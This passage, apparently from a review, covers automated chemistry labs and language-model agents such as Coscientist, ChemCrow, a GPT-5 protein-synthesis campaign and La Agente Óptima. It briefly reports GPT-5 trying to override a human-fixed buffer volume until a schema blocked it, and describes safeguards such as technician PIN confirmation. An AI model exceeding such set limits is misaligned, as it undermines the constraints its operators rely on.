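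For the mass test, the group calculated the *m*/*z* values of 110 chemically plausible assemblies in advance. An assembly can pick up different numbers of negative ions from the solution, and each one changes both its mass and its charge. The cage has a mass of about 2,736 and a charge of +8, and each negative ion adds about 280 to the mass and takes 1 from the charge. With *n* of them attached,

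*m*/*z* = (2,736 + 280*n*) / (8 − *n*),

which is about 549 for *n* = 2 and 715 for *n* = 3. The instrument found both. The full list had 1,110 values, so a single match could easily be a coincidence, and the group therefore required two. (The supplementary records list only one matching ion for two of the mixtures that passed this test, but both failed on NMR anyway.)

Two mixtures passed both tests, one containing the cage and the other a helix-shaped assembly called a helicate. The synthesizer made each six more times, and all 12 repeats matched the originals. It then added a different guest to each of the six samples of each assembly, and the software checked for shifts in the host's NMR peaks. The cage bound three of the guests: cyclohexane, cyclohexanol and *tert*-butanol. The helicate bound none, as expected for a structure without a cavity. The whole run took three days.

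A referee asked for a count of correct and incorrect decisions under each test, and the group pointed to its record of every reaction instead. Chemists had repeated all 18 mixtures by hand and examined them with a stronger NMR instrument, so the record does allow a count:

| Result of the automated tests | Mixtures | What the chemists found |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 2 | Two complexes |
| Passed NMR only | 5 | One complex, one unidentified structure, three with nothing clear |
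| Passed mass only | 2 | One complex, one with nothing clear |
| Failed both | 9 | Two complexes, seven with nothing clear |

The rules had no false positives, but they found only two of the six complexes the chemists identified. One of the missed complexes fell apart in the mass spectrometer. Another was missed because the benchtop NMR software counted too many peaks. The other two were mixed with a lot of unreacted starting material, and a chemist might reasonably have passed over them too.

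Requiring only one pass would have caught four of the six complexes and the unidentified structure. It would also have sent nine mixtures to the next stage instead of two, for 54 repeat reactions instead of 12, and four of the nine would have been dead ends. The stricter rule is sensible if repeats are expensive, but the looser one might have been better for a search meant to "expect the unexpected", as Dai and colleagues put it.

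### A reaction driven by light

For the third application, the group added a commercial photoreactor to show that the system could work with new equipment. The synthesizer filled and sealed the vials, and a robot carried them to the photoreactor and brought them back after 16 hours of light. The experiment compared six catalysts for one known reaction and included a control without a catalyst.

Three of the six catalysts worked. The product accounted for 100% of the relevant chromatogram area with two of them and 87% with the third. The other three catalysts and the control gave no product. The experiment was a useful test of the equipment, but the software only sorted the results and did not have to choose a later experiment.

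### What the referees doubted

The referees liked the engineering but questioned how much the system decided. One objected that the first stage tested every available reaction, and wrote that "a team of trained undergraduates could replicate this work" with a checklist. The group replied that more than two million known compounds contain one of its building blocks, so chemists have to narrow the field. That is true, but it supports the referee's point, because people chose the first experiments and the software made no choices until the first results were in. After that, the software saved work, since repeating all 18 mixtures six times would have taken 108 reactions.

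As for the undergraduates, the group answered that it had aimed to match human decisions, and that the software makes them in seconds at any hour. This is a fair defence. Sriram Vijayakrishnan, who led the synthesis work, recalls in The Engineer that interpreting the data for a PhD often took as long as setting up the experiments.

Another referee called the system automated rather than autonomous, because the workflow was "open-loop" and people had to change the rules for each new purpose. Dai and colleagues accept that it is not closed-loop, a term they reserve for optimization, but they argue that software that uses earlier results to select later experiments is autonomous. They also point out that people set the objective in Bayesian optimization too. Both sides are partly right, because the system did more than work through a list but could only choose whether to continue with each reaction.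 Chemistry World's phrase "advanced AI decision-making model" greatly exaggerates the sophistication of a few thresholds and a look-up table.

A third concern was that the study had no hypothesis or benchmark, so it would have counted as a success whatever the chemistry produced. The group responded by adding the lessons it had learned, including the unexpected ring and the need for very reliable equipment, since the workflow had taken more than a year to develop and debug. These additions are useful, but they don't provide a benchmark. A good benchmark would have been to give chemists the same spectra without the software's decisions and compare their choices with the software's.

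The group was careful about claiming novelty, perhaps because of the A-Lab dispute, which it cited as a warning against relying on one kind of measurement. Both the cage and the helicate were already known. Nobody had reported cyclohexanol binding inside this cage, but the group did not present the binding as a discovery, because a closely related iron cage was known to bind cyclohexanol.

### What fixed rules gain and lose

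The main advantage of the rules is that people can read every decision. For each mixture, they can look up which test it failed and why, for example "too many peaks". The group also released the raw data and the decision code as *Data and Code Examples* (2024), so other chemists can rerun the analysis or try different thresholds. The four missed complexes would have been much harder to explain if a neural network had given each mixture a single score.

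Keeping the tests separate also reveals surprising results that a combined score could hide. The unidentified structure came from mixture 9, which had the simple NMR spectrum of a symmetric assembly but none of the masses on the list. Averaging the two results would have made the mixture look mediocre, whereas the disagreement between them gave chemists a reason to look again. They have not been able to grow suitable crystals, so the structure is still unknown. The software had rejected the mixture, but people followed it up. Checking every mixture by hand was possible with 18 but would not be with thousands.

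The rules also cover only the kinds of success that chemists have described in advance. An assembly missing from the list of 110 would normally fail the mass test, however interesting it was. Adam's hypotheses were limited in a similar way.

Rules need no training data, which helps when experiments are slow and expensive. In its reply to the referees, the group contrasted the rules with another laboratory's neural network, which had learned from 440 reactions and identified the correct type of reactivity only 56% of the time. The comparison is weak because the tasks differ. The rules were correct for 13 of the 17 metal-ion mixtures with a clear outcome, but rejecting every mixture would have been correct for 11.

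Chemists have to revise the rules for each new kind of chemistry. Dai and colleagues call their decision-maker "application-agnostic", but that is accurate only for the software that finds peaks and combines the tests' verdicts. The tests changed with each application, and the NMR test was dropped wherever the spectra were too crowded. Setting up a new application took about a day of human effort, including choosing the chemistry and loading the machine. That is little work for chemists who already know what a successful result looks like, but in a less familiar area they might have to run many experiments by hand before they could write a useful test. The group suggests language models as a future interface for chemists new to automation, not as a replacement for the rules.

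## Language models take over the planning

The software behind Liverpool's exploratory robots could drop a reaction, but people had written the plan and the tests. Since 2023, some laboratories have used language models for much of that writing. A language model is trained on a huge body of text to continue a piece of writing. It produces only text, so other software runs certain parts of its output as commands and adds the results to the model's next input.

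### From a goal in words to the next experiment

Suppose the chemist with the heated tube gives the job to a language model. One turn of the loop might go like this:

1. The chemist types the goal: find conditions that give more product, in at most 20 experiments.
2. The model looks up how other chemists have run similar reactions and reads the manual for the pumps.
3. It writes a short program that sets the pumps and the heater, and the laboratory's software runs it.
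4. It reads what comes back, which may be a yield, a spectrum or an error message.
5. It decides whether to repeat the experiment, correct the program, try other conditions or stop.

A Bayesian optimizer does only part of the fifth step, which is to pick the other conditions.

| | Bayesian optimizer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A number to raise or lower | A request in words, often with a number attached |
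| Inputs | Past settings and their results | The same, plus manuals, articles, error messages and spectra |
| Outputs | The next point or batch of points in the parameter space | Text, including experiment designs, programs, explanations and requests for new reagents |
| Action space | Settings within limits that people fixed | Whatever the surrounding software will run, such as searches, calculations and instrument commands |
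| Knowledge of chemistry | Only what people build into the variables and the model | A great deal, learned from text, with some errors |

### Three roles

A language model can take three roles in the loop. As an interface, it turns a request into commands for software and instruments. King describes language models as this kind of link between scientists, programs, databases and equipment. As a supervisor, it sets up a conventional optimizer, monitors the campaign and intervenes when something goes wrong, while the optimizer picks most of the experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example. As a chooser, the model proposes the experiments itself, as Claude did in the dye-mixing laboratory.

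One system can both serve as an interface and choose experiments, but it helps to judge these roles separately. A good interface saves people programming work even if it contributes no original ideas about chemistry, while a system that chooses experiments has to find better ones than a simpler decision rule would.

### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, one of the first systems to connect a language model to laboratory equipment. OpenAI's GPT-4 did the planning and could issue four commands. GOOGLE searched the web, DOCUMENTATION searched equipment manuals, PYTHON ran calculations, and EXPERIMENT sent code to an instrument or wrote out a procedure for people to follow.

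In the main laboratory test, Coscientist had to carry out two standard palladium-catalysed reactions, a Suzuki coupling and a Sonogashira coupling. People prepared a plate with stock solutions of the possible starting materials, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent, and placed it in a pipetting robot. Coscientist read about the reactions online, picked ingredients from the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The first version used the wrong name for a heating and shaking module command, so Coscientist looked up the correct name in the manual and fixed the program, which then ran. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

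People still moved the plates by hand, though Boiko and colleagues report that no human decisions were involved. That is accurate for the steps after the request, but whoever stocked the plate had already ruled out most of the possible mistakes. The reactions are also textbook chemistry, and about half of the pages Coscientist consulted were from Wikipedia. It was more impressive that Coscientist repaired its own program, which none of the earlier decision rules could have attempted.

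Interpreting results was harder. In another test, Coscientist had to identify the red, yellow and blue liquids in three wells. It took samples, requested absorbance measurements and wrote code to analyse them, but solved the problem only after a prompt to consider how different colours absorb light. It also wrote working code in a programming language new to GPT-4 to analyse a caffeine sample at a commercial cloud laboratory. The instrument injected an air bubble with the sample, which Boiko and colleagues took as a sign that such laboratories need automatic quality control.

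The "successful reaction optimization" listed in the article's abstract used existing data, and Coscientist ran no new reactions for it. The model chose up to 20 combinations of reagents from a few hundred whose yields other researchers had already recorded, and the software looked up each yield. GPT-4's choices improved as results came in. The older GPT-3.5 mostly failed because it could not write its choices in the required format, a problem that a conventional optimizer doesn't have. Coscientist chose the experiments in these tests, but in the laboratory it served mainly as an interface, and the coupling results did not lead to a second round of reactions.

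### ChemCrow

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, which was almost entirely an interface between GPT-4 and 18 expert-built tools, including programs for planning syntheses, searching the literature and checking safety. The model wrote a thought, the name of a tool and an input for it, and then stopped. The software ran the tool and returned its output as an "observation", and the cycle repeated until the model had an answer.

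When asked to plan and make an insect repellent, ChemCrow chose DEET and sent the procedure to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic synthesis platform. It also made three known catalysts. Procedures from the planning software often fail the platform's checks, for example because they use too little solvent, and a person normally has to correct them. ChemCrow used the error messages to revise the procedures until the platform accepted them. The feedback in this loop came from software checks before the experiment, not from experimental results.

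Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person with the same tools would probably have got the same result. This describes the system well, though they present it as a minor caveat. ChemCrow removed the work of connecting the tools, and the four syntheses don't test whether it can choose experiments well.

People also asked ChemCrow to train a model on existing data and suggest a new molecule that absorbs light at 369 nm. The group had the molecule made. It was new, but it absorbed most strongly at 336 nm, 33 nm below the target.

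The study also shows a risk in letting language models judge scientific work. Four chemists compared ChemCrow's answers to 14 tasks with those of GPT-4 without tools, and mostly preferred ChemCrow's because the chemistry was more accurate. A language model that graded the same answers preferred GPT-4's, which were more fluent and looked more complete.

### Six rounds of protein synthesis with GPT-5

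A much larger campaign used a language model to choose the experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston, a set of robots that Ginkgo Bioworks operates through software. They wanted to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method makes proteins without living cells by mixing DNA that encodes the protein with lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria), salts, energy sources and molecular building blocks. The objective was to lower the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

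Each 384-well plate had room for four copies each of 78 recipes, plus standards and controls. GPT-5 wrote the recipes for each plate, the robots mixed and incubated them, and the software returned the protein yields to the model.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results or examples |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the reagents GPT-5 had suggested |
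| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, data-analysis software, the best earlier study, fuller data, better lysate and a new DNA template |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar conditions to round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Designs selected with a scoring guide by human experts |

The published totals differ. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 recipes over the six rounds, but the recipes in the table add up to 28,008. Elsewhere they give over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, as does OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). With four copies of each, 36,000 recipes would mean about 144,000 reactions in six months. By any of these counts, the campaign was far larger than the mobile robotic chemist's 688 experiments.

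GPT-5 also wrote laboratory notebook entries about the results. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) quotes Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty, who called seeing the first one a "really wild moment". Some entries were useful. Those from round 0 included criticism of the large differences between copies of the same recipe, often more than 40%, which a Bayesian optimizer would have treated as noise. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

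The entries also included so many proposed reagents that the group asked GPT-5 to rank them, then bought those available for purchase. Among them were cheaper forms of the building blocks for RNA. Olsen and co-workers had found these important for cutting costs, but GPT-5 suggested them before the group gave it the Olsen study. The model had in effect proposed a larger parameter space, and people decided what to add.

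### Where the 40% saving came from

With the best recipe, the protein cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 with Olsen's. The recipe also produced 27% more protein per litre (3.04 g against 2.39 g). The saving seems real, but only part of it was due to GPT-5.

Lysate and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe, and GPT-5 did not choose the amount of either. People had fixed 5 µL of lysate, 2 µL of DNA solution and 2 µL of a standard buffer in every 20 µL reaction, which left 11 µL for the model to fill. The fixed amounts of lysate and DNA were already lower than Olsen's, with 25% lysate instead of 30% and 5 nM of DNA instead of 8.7 nM. Calculated from the published prices and yields, the cost of a litre of reaction mixture fell by about $390. Cheaper reagents account for only about $65 of that, and most of the rest came from using less lysate and DNA.

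The rest of the saving came from the higher yield. GPT-5's recipes probably account for much of this, because using less lysate normally makes less protein. But Ginkgo's staff had also improved the lysate and redesigned the DNA template. Performance jumped in round 3, when these improvements were introduced along with internet access, analysis software and Olsen's study. The comparison uses Olsen's published figures, but running Olsen's recipe with the new lysate and DNA would have shown how much the model's recipes added. In its announcement, OpenAI links the result to the model's access to a computer, a browser and papers, and mentions people's protocol improvements only among the limitations.

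The record came from small tubes that people filled by hand. The reaction needs oxygen, and more reaches the mixture in a tube than in a tiny well. The $422 recipe made 3.04 g of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 g in the 384-well plates that the loop used, the lowest plate yield of the six best recipes in the article. It won because people retested a varied group of promising recipes. The loop had measured plate yield as a convenient substitute for the result that mattered, much as Ada measured pseudomobility.

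GPT-5 offered several explanations for the results, which Smith and colleagues consider plausible but in need of further experiments. In round 5, for example, recipes with spermidine, a cheap additive, gave about twice the typical yield of those without it. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes got spermidine, so those recipes may have been better in other ways too. A simple experiment would test the same recipes with and without spermidine.

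The group also tried one of its best recipes on 12 other proteins. Six of them appeared clearly in a standard gel test, so the recipes may need more work for each new protein. The group did not test another decision rule on the same task, and direct comparisons have come from smaller experiments.

### What the checks caught

A language model can design an experiment that looks convincing but that no robot could perform, so before each run, software compared the design with a schema, a formal description of a valid plate. The schema covered the layout, standards, controls, number of copies, available reagents and permitted volumes. Because some designs failed this check, GPT-5 wrote twice as many as the group needed.

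Smith and colleagues found serious errors in only two of the 480 plates that ran. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells held more than 20 µL. The group then changed the schema to block this. In the other, a mistake in converting nanolitres to microlitres left only glucose and ribose in the recipes, and the wells made no protein.

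Two errors in 480 plates is a good record, but it covers only the plates that ran. The schema had already rejected invalid designs, so the figure does not measure how often GPT-5 made mistakes. The glucose plate passed because it was physically possible, although a biochemist would have seen that it was pointless. Scientific merit was harder to check. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and scored each design, but some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores. The model used to grade ChemCrow was also a poor judge of chemistry.

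Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robot procedures, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines. The group kept GPT-5 away from the procedures to focus it on the recipes. GPT-5 therefore controlled a much narrower range of physical actions than Coscientist did, although its campaign was thousands of times larger.

### Laboratories that build their own skills

In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give language models the engineering work that Ginkgo kept for its staff. Their system, which uses GPT-6 Astra, starts from a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory, and any control software the instruments already have, then builds what is missing in three main steps.

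First, an agent (a language model that can use tools repeatedly) builds a digital twin, a 3D simulation of the laboratory that tracks the state of the real instruments. For each device, it looks for an existing computer model or builds a rough one from manuals and photographs. It then compares the twin with pictures from the robot's camera and corrects the positions in the twin.

Next, the agent plans robot movements in the twin and, with the user's approval, tries them on the real equipment. Driving the robot across the room usually works on the first try, but putting a plate into a tight holder needs millimetre precision, so the agent adjusts the movement using cameras and force sensors.

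Finally, the agent saves a successful sequence as an ordinary Python script, which Bai and colleagues call a skill. The script runs without the language model because the model's reasoning was too slow for the chemistry. The model takes over again only if something happens that the script does not cover.

One skill was opening the sample drawer of a liquid chromatograph made for human hands. Researchers fitted magnets to the drawer so that the robot could pull it, but the magnets came loose before the drawer was fully open. The agent tried other movements in the twin and chose to hook one finger of the gripper behind the front panel. In 2020, the Liverpool group had to program its robot to work around a chromatograph's awkward parking button, whereas here the agent found much of the solution, though people supplied the magnets and some of the measurements.

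### The quantum-dot run

The most complete demonstration was the synthesis of cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. A person prepared the stock solutions, filled the source plate, and told the system which plates and pipette tips were available. The agent then designed a 96-well experiment that tested every combination of four proportions of a stabilizing molecule, three proportions of a sulfur source, and four pH values twice.

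The language model wrote a pipetting program of 236 commands and tested it in a simulator. The software recorded a digital fingerprint of the reviewed program so that the equipment would not run an altered version. The operator approved the plan, and the robots started. After the pipetting, the arm went through 19 stages to move the plate, seal it, change its grip and load the plate into a plate reader. The reader held the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured it every hour.

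Wells at pH 10, the highest value tested, glowed most strongly, and the best well was still getting brighter at the last measurement. Better conditions may therefore lie at a higher pH or a longer time. A second plate was the obvious next step, and an optimizer from 2020 would have proposed another experiment from the same results, but Bai and colleagues report only one plate. The agent had tested every combination on its own grid, so this was an automated screen, not a closed-loop campaign.

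The system therefore served mainly as an interface, though an unusually broad one, because it built much of its own connection to the equipment. It also chose the experiments on the plate, but only once and without any results to learn from.

All of the physical tests began in laboratories full of equipment, which qualifies the article's claim that the system can start from an empty room. The agent also designed a crowded glovebox and a workflow across several floors of a building, but only in simulation. The clearest example of new physical equipment was a plastic holder for three vials. The agent sent its design for the holder to a 3D printer, and a robot arm installed the printed part.

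On RoboChem-Flex, the Amsterdam flow reactor, the agent built a twin and a model of its 28 liquid channels in about 90 minutes. In 12 new tests, the model predicted to within 1.4 seconds when liquid would pass through a reactor, a trip that takes five to ten minutes. People still had to help set the depth of a needle, which the cameras could not judge, and to intervene when an agent acted on a wrong assumption or two agents kept disagreeing. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether saved skills reduce the work needed for the next task, though that reduction is the main reason to build such a system.

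### Other laboratories in late 2026

Google's system closes the loop. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes its digital twin, VERID, which tracks where everything is and what each container holds. Every block of commands must pass a simulation before it reaches the robots. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report, the agents design molecules, test them with a pipetting robot and use the results to revise the next designs. In one screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system at first accepted a molecule as an improvement, but controls showed that the molecule did not really recognize its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. It therefore chooses what to test as well as serving as an interface, though researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the plans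 and supervise the robots.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) at the University of Toronto gave an agent a smaller part of the loop. Within limits people set for the campaign, it chose measurements, interpreted mass spectra, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants. Chemists agreed with its readings of the spectra. Its ranking matched that of a conventional script, so the script would have been enough for that task, and the agent is more useful for spotting failures.

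The same approach has spread beyond chemistry. *JARVIS* (2026) describes an agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards. Each new design needs a different building program, so the agent checks it in a digital twin of the workbench and then measures the finished board. *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026) cites agents that align samples in an X-ray beam and tune part of a particle accelerator.

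Qin and colleagues plan to connect the language model in their dye-mixing laboratory to the robot's programming interface, which would let the model change the procedure as well as the four volumes.

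## From parameter spaces to goals stated in plain language

Specifying an experiment for a closed loop means defining everything the software needs to choose a run and judge its result. In the older laboratories, people did this themselves, in code or a settings file. A language model can start from an ordinary sentence, but the optimizer behind it still needs the same numbers, so the model has to fill in whatever the sentence omits.

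### One task written twice

Suppose the chemist with the heated tube can also change the amount of a reagent. A full specification, with invented details, might look like this:

| Part | Written specification |
|---|---|
| Variables and ranges | Temperature, 30 to 100 °C; time, 2 to 20 minutes; reagent, 1 to 2 equivalents |
| Fixed conditions | Toluene as the solvent, one concentration of starting material |
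| Constraint | No more than 10 minutes above 90 °C, because solids then block the tube |
| Objective | Percentage yield, minus 5 points for each equivalent of reagent above 1 |
| Failed runs | Repeat once, then leave out |
| Budget | 20 experiments |

The chemist might instead type: "Get me more product without wasting reagent, and have something for me by tomorrow." That leaves the planner to choose:

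- which conditions to vary, and whether the solvent is one of them
- how far each condition may go
- which combinations to avoid
- whether "more product" means a higher yield, more grams per hour or a purer product
- how to measure wasted reagent, and how much yield to give up to avoid it
- which experiments to run first, and which decision rule to use afterwards
- what to record when a run fails
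- how many experiments to run, and when to stop early

These choices can change which conditions score best. Suppose one set of conditions gives an 80% yield with 2 equivalents of reagent, and another gives 74% with 1.2. The chemist's sentence fits a penalty of either 5 or 10 points for each equivalent beyond the first. With a penalty of 5, the first set scores higher, 75 to 73. With a penalty of 10, the second set scores higher, 72 to 70.

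A person who fills in the table can choose badly too, but has to write down an answer to each question. Chen and colleagues conclude from existing laboratories that the definition of the actions, constraints and objective often matters more than small differences between algorithms. For example, McMullen's benzaldehyde search did much better with more variables.

### Forms and menus

Writing a good specification takes skill. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that many real problems need work, such as reducing the number of variables, before the standard software can handle them, and that many experimental scientists lack the machine learning background to do it.

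Some tools make this easier without using a language model. *BASIL* (2026) describes software with forms for creating a campaign and entering results. *Honegumi* (Baird and Falkowski, 2025) presents a grid of options that produces a tested Python script from the user's selections. Both tools reduce the programming needed and keep the choices visible, but the user still has to know which options to pick.

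In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) argue that ordinary Bayesian optimization uses expert knowledge only indirectly, through fixed bounds, hand-designed variables and curated lists of candidates. They propose an agent that would consider the literature and the laboratory's limits before each experiment. They have not yet reported results, but a group led from the University of Toronto has tested a related approach on real equipment.

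### How La Agente Óptima sets up a campaign

La Agente Óptima, or Óptima for short, turns a plain-language request into a Bayesian optimization campaign. Möller and colleagues described it in September 2026. A coordinating agent talks to the operator and interprets the results. It passes the technical work to a specialist agent, which writes a Python program for the campaign and instructions for running it.

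A separate service stores the campaign as a typed record. The record declares each variable's type and permitted values, so the software can reject invalid entries. The Python program gets the next experiment from this service, sends it to the laboratory and returns the result. The service chooses experiments with a surrogate model and a form of expected improvement, and no language model takes part in the routine cycle. Monitoring software activates the coordinating agent when something needs attention, such as a failed run.

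Möller and colleagues compared this design with simpler ones on an artificial problem with six variables and many local peaks, where results were scored from 0 to 1. After 60 attempts, the full design averaged 0.77 and an agent that had to call the optimizer itself at every step averaged 0.32, each over only three runs. On a table of 1,728 recorded reactions, both designs found a yield of at least 90% in every run, so the advantage depends on the problem.

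An agent that can write its own programs needs less software made specially for each task, but King points out that it also has to be more reliable, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. On the flow reactor RoboChem-Flex, the agent therefore had to go through a separate program called RoBridge, which:

- allows only one campaign at a time
- rejects conditions outside the limits of the installed equipment
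- refuses to run any chemistry until a technician at the robot has confirmed, with a name and PIN, which vials are in place
- stops for a person if the same fault happens twice in a row

A remote agent cannot give the technician's confirmation itself. These checks prevent many impossible or unauthorized runs, but they don't assess whether an experiment is worth doing.

### Five days of flow chemistry

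The RoboChem-Flex campaign used light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a molecule. Óptima could choose among five catalysts and two oxidants, and could vary the reaction time, the light intensity, and the amounts of catalyst, oxidant and trifluoroacetic anhydride, which supplies the trifluoromethyl group.

The operator's files allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but RoBridge's description of the installed lamp listed only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, so Óptima restricted the search to those settings. With a conventional script, someone would have had to notice the mismatch.

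Óptima first picked six varied experiments, the best of which gave a 30.0% yield. Bayesian optimization chose the next 14 and raised the best yield to 48.5%. The operator then asked Óptima to optimize yield alone, and it moved all 20 results into a new campaign with that objective. The next experiment gave 58.8%, which remained the best of the 23 valid experiments. The robot was in use for 34 hours, but the agent's work took 2 hours and 16 minutes.

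A human-directed campaign on the same reaction and platform, also using Bayesian optimization, reached 70.9% in 50 experiments. It had reached 63.9% by the time its spending on chemicals and solvents matched the total for Óptima's campaign. Óptima's best conditions used less reagent per gram of product. The two campaigns searched different ranges and started differently, so Möller and colleagues rightly don't claim that either search strategy is better.

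The operator also had to correct the specification. The original files did not specify the type of NMR measurement, so Óptima's program left the instrument on its default, which measures hydrogen, although the analysis needed a fluorine signal. When the operator asked about the measurement, Óptima said the default might be worth checking but left the run in the queue. The run failed because another setting did not suit the default measurement, and Óptima changed that setting rather than the measurement type. The operator then noticed that the measurement type was wrong and told Óptima to undo its change.

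### A green score written by the agent

For the first 20 experiments, the operator had asked for high yields and, as a secondary aim, "a green metric of your choice". Óptima wrote this one:

*G* = 100 × [1 − (*c* + *a* + *o* + *d*) / 4].

Here *c*, *a* and *o* are the amounts of catalyst, anhydride and oxidant, each rescaled so that 0 is the lowest amount allowed and 1 the highest. The light dose, *d*, is the lamp setting (from 0 to 1) multiplied by the reaction time, rescaled in the same way. Óptima then combined *G* with the yield, *Y*, into a single number to maximize:

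*D* = (*Y*/100)⁰·⁸ × (*G*/100)⁰·².

This is a sensible measure, and Möller and colleagues note that it resembles ones that operators had designed by hand for earlier campaigns. But it counts the shortest allowed reaction time, two minutes, as zero, so a two-minute run at full light is scored as having the same light dose as one in the dark. One such run got a perfect green score of 100 with a yield of 15.2%. The score also depends on the permitted ranges. The same recipe would score differently in a campaign with other limits, so it would be wrong to use the score to compare "greenness" between campaigns.

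The weights were hard to judge without a calculation. Before the campaign, Óptima summarized the objective as "yield-dominant" but did not give the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After 16 valid results, the operator asked how the scoring worked, and Óptima explained it clearly.

When the yield jumped to 58.8%, Óptima suggested that the green score had been limiting the amounts of catalyst and anhydride. The formula only weakly supports this. The 48.5% experiment had a green score of 82.5, which makes *D* about 0.54. The 58.8% experiment had a green score of 74.4, which makes *D* about 0.62, so it would have scored higher under the old objective too, as would any yield above about 50% at that green score. Dropping the green score may still have changed which experiment the optimizer tried next.

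### Failed measurements recorded as 180°

The other physical campaign used RAISE, a platform that mixes liquids and photographs a droplet on a surface. The angle between the surface and the edge of the droplet, called the contact angle, is smaller when the liquid spreads more. The operator wanted a mixture of water, ethanol and the surfactant SDS with a contact angle of 65°, give or take 1°.

Óptima's program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the largest possible angle. Each failure therefore counted as missing the target by 115°, while the two starting mixtures had missed it by 6.4° and 7.7°. Like a false yield of zero, a false reading of 180° distorts the surrogate model's predictions for similar mixtures.

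The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the platform could not make because combining two stock solutions limited ethanol to about 50%. The operator had not mentioned this limit. After the false reading, all eight of the optimizer's next suggestions had less than 20% ethanol. Once the operator explained the limit, Óptima lowered the upper bound to 50% and started a new campaign with the 13 valid results. Within two experiments, the search found a mixture with 32% ethanol and an angle of 68.6°, the best so far.

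Two more failures followed, at 30 to 36% ethanol. A light behind the droplet had shifted slightly, so the software could not find the droplet's outline. The mixtures were fine, but the program again recorded 180°, this time in the most promising region.

When Óptima reviewed the results, it recognized that a failed measurement is missing data, not a bad result. With the operator's approval, it started a third campaign from the 18 valid results. The new program would repeat a failed measurement up to twice and leave it out if it still failed. Five more experiments brought the angle to 68.1°. The operator had time for one more experiment, which Óptima chose without the optimizer. That experiment used the maximum 50% ethanol and reached 67.8°, still outside the target range.

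Óptima concluded that mixtures of these ingredients probably could not reach 65°, and recommended repeating the best mixture before trying others. That was good advice, because three measurements of one mixture had ranged from 71.4° to 73.6°, so the 0.3° difference between the last two best results means little.

Óptima made the repair, but its own specialist agent had written the faulty rule. The chemist's sentence in the heated-tube example also doesn't specify what to record after a failure, and few people would think to mention it. Óptima never identified the fault with the light. An experimentalist found it, and the camera images might have helped Óptima find it too.

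### What plain language makes easier

Plain-language goals make it much easier to change a campaign after it has started. Someone with a hand-written program would have to stop it, save the results, rewrite the objective and reload them. Óptima did this when the operator dropped the green score, and again after the mistaken 180° readings.

It also revised a badly posed problem in a purely computational search for porous crystals that could separate xenon from krypton. The operator's request described each crystal by three parts, and Óptima treated these as independent choices. That gave 2,800 combinations, of which only 420 could exist. Half of the first 30 evaluations went to impossible crystals.

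When the operator asked whether to continue, Óptima recommended replacing the three variables with a list of valid crystals. The new list had 109 entries, and all 50 of the next evaluations worked. The best score rose only from 0.487 to 0.502, so the revision mainly prevented wasted evaluations.

Möller and colleagues also present Óptima as a way for scientists to run such campaigns without specialist training. This is plausible, but the flow campaign did not test it. The operator supplied five data files and wrote a request of nearly 300 words, naming the optimization software and asking Óptima to consider the surrogate model, the acquisition function and the stopping rule. The operator also sent 69 messages during the campaign. A fair test would be to give Óptima to chemists who have never used Bayesian optimization and have an expert check their campaigns.

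### Choices that move from the person to the model

The disadvantage is that the language model makes choices the user may never see. Möller and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by giving the specialist's job to eight language models. Each wrote campaigns for the same problems, with the same optimization service and a budget of 60 attempts. None of the models picked the experiments directly.

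On the recorded reactions, the average best yield ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the model. Some of these averages include only one or two runs, so they don't rank the models reliably, but they suggest that the setup affects the result. Seven of the 48 runs did not make exactly the 60 attempts budgeted.

Results varied even between runs of the same model. With GPT-5.4 as the specialist, one run needed 44 attempts to find a yield of 90%, while the other two averaged about 16. Chance explains some of this, since nobody fixed the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. The model was also free to set up each campaign differently, so repeating the same request in the same laboratory can produce a different experiment.

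This makes comparisons harder. If two laboratories ask for "greener" conditions and their agents write different formulas, the better score may only reflect an easier formula. The laboratories can still compare yields if they measure them the same way and treat failed runs alike.

### Written specifications and action logs

It helps to have the agent write out its choices before the campaign starts. Óptima showed the operator a table of variables and ranges and an example of the exact request it would send to the robot, so the operator could check these without reading the whole program. In the oxidant study by Liu and colleagues, a person approves the details of each campaign, and the agent can start runs only through tools that keep a record. The article reproduces in full the campaign instructions given to the agent.

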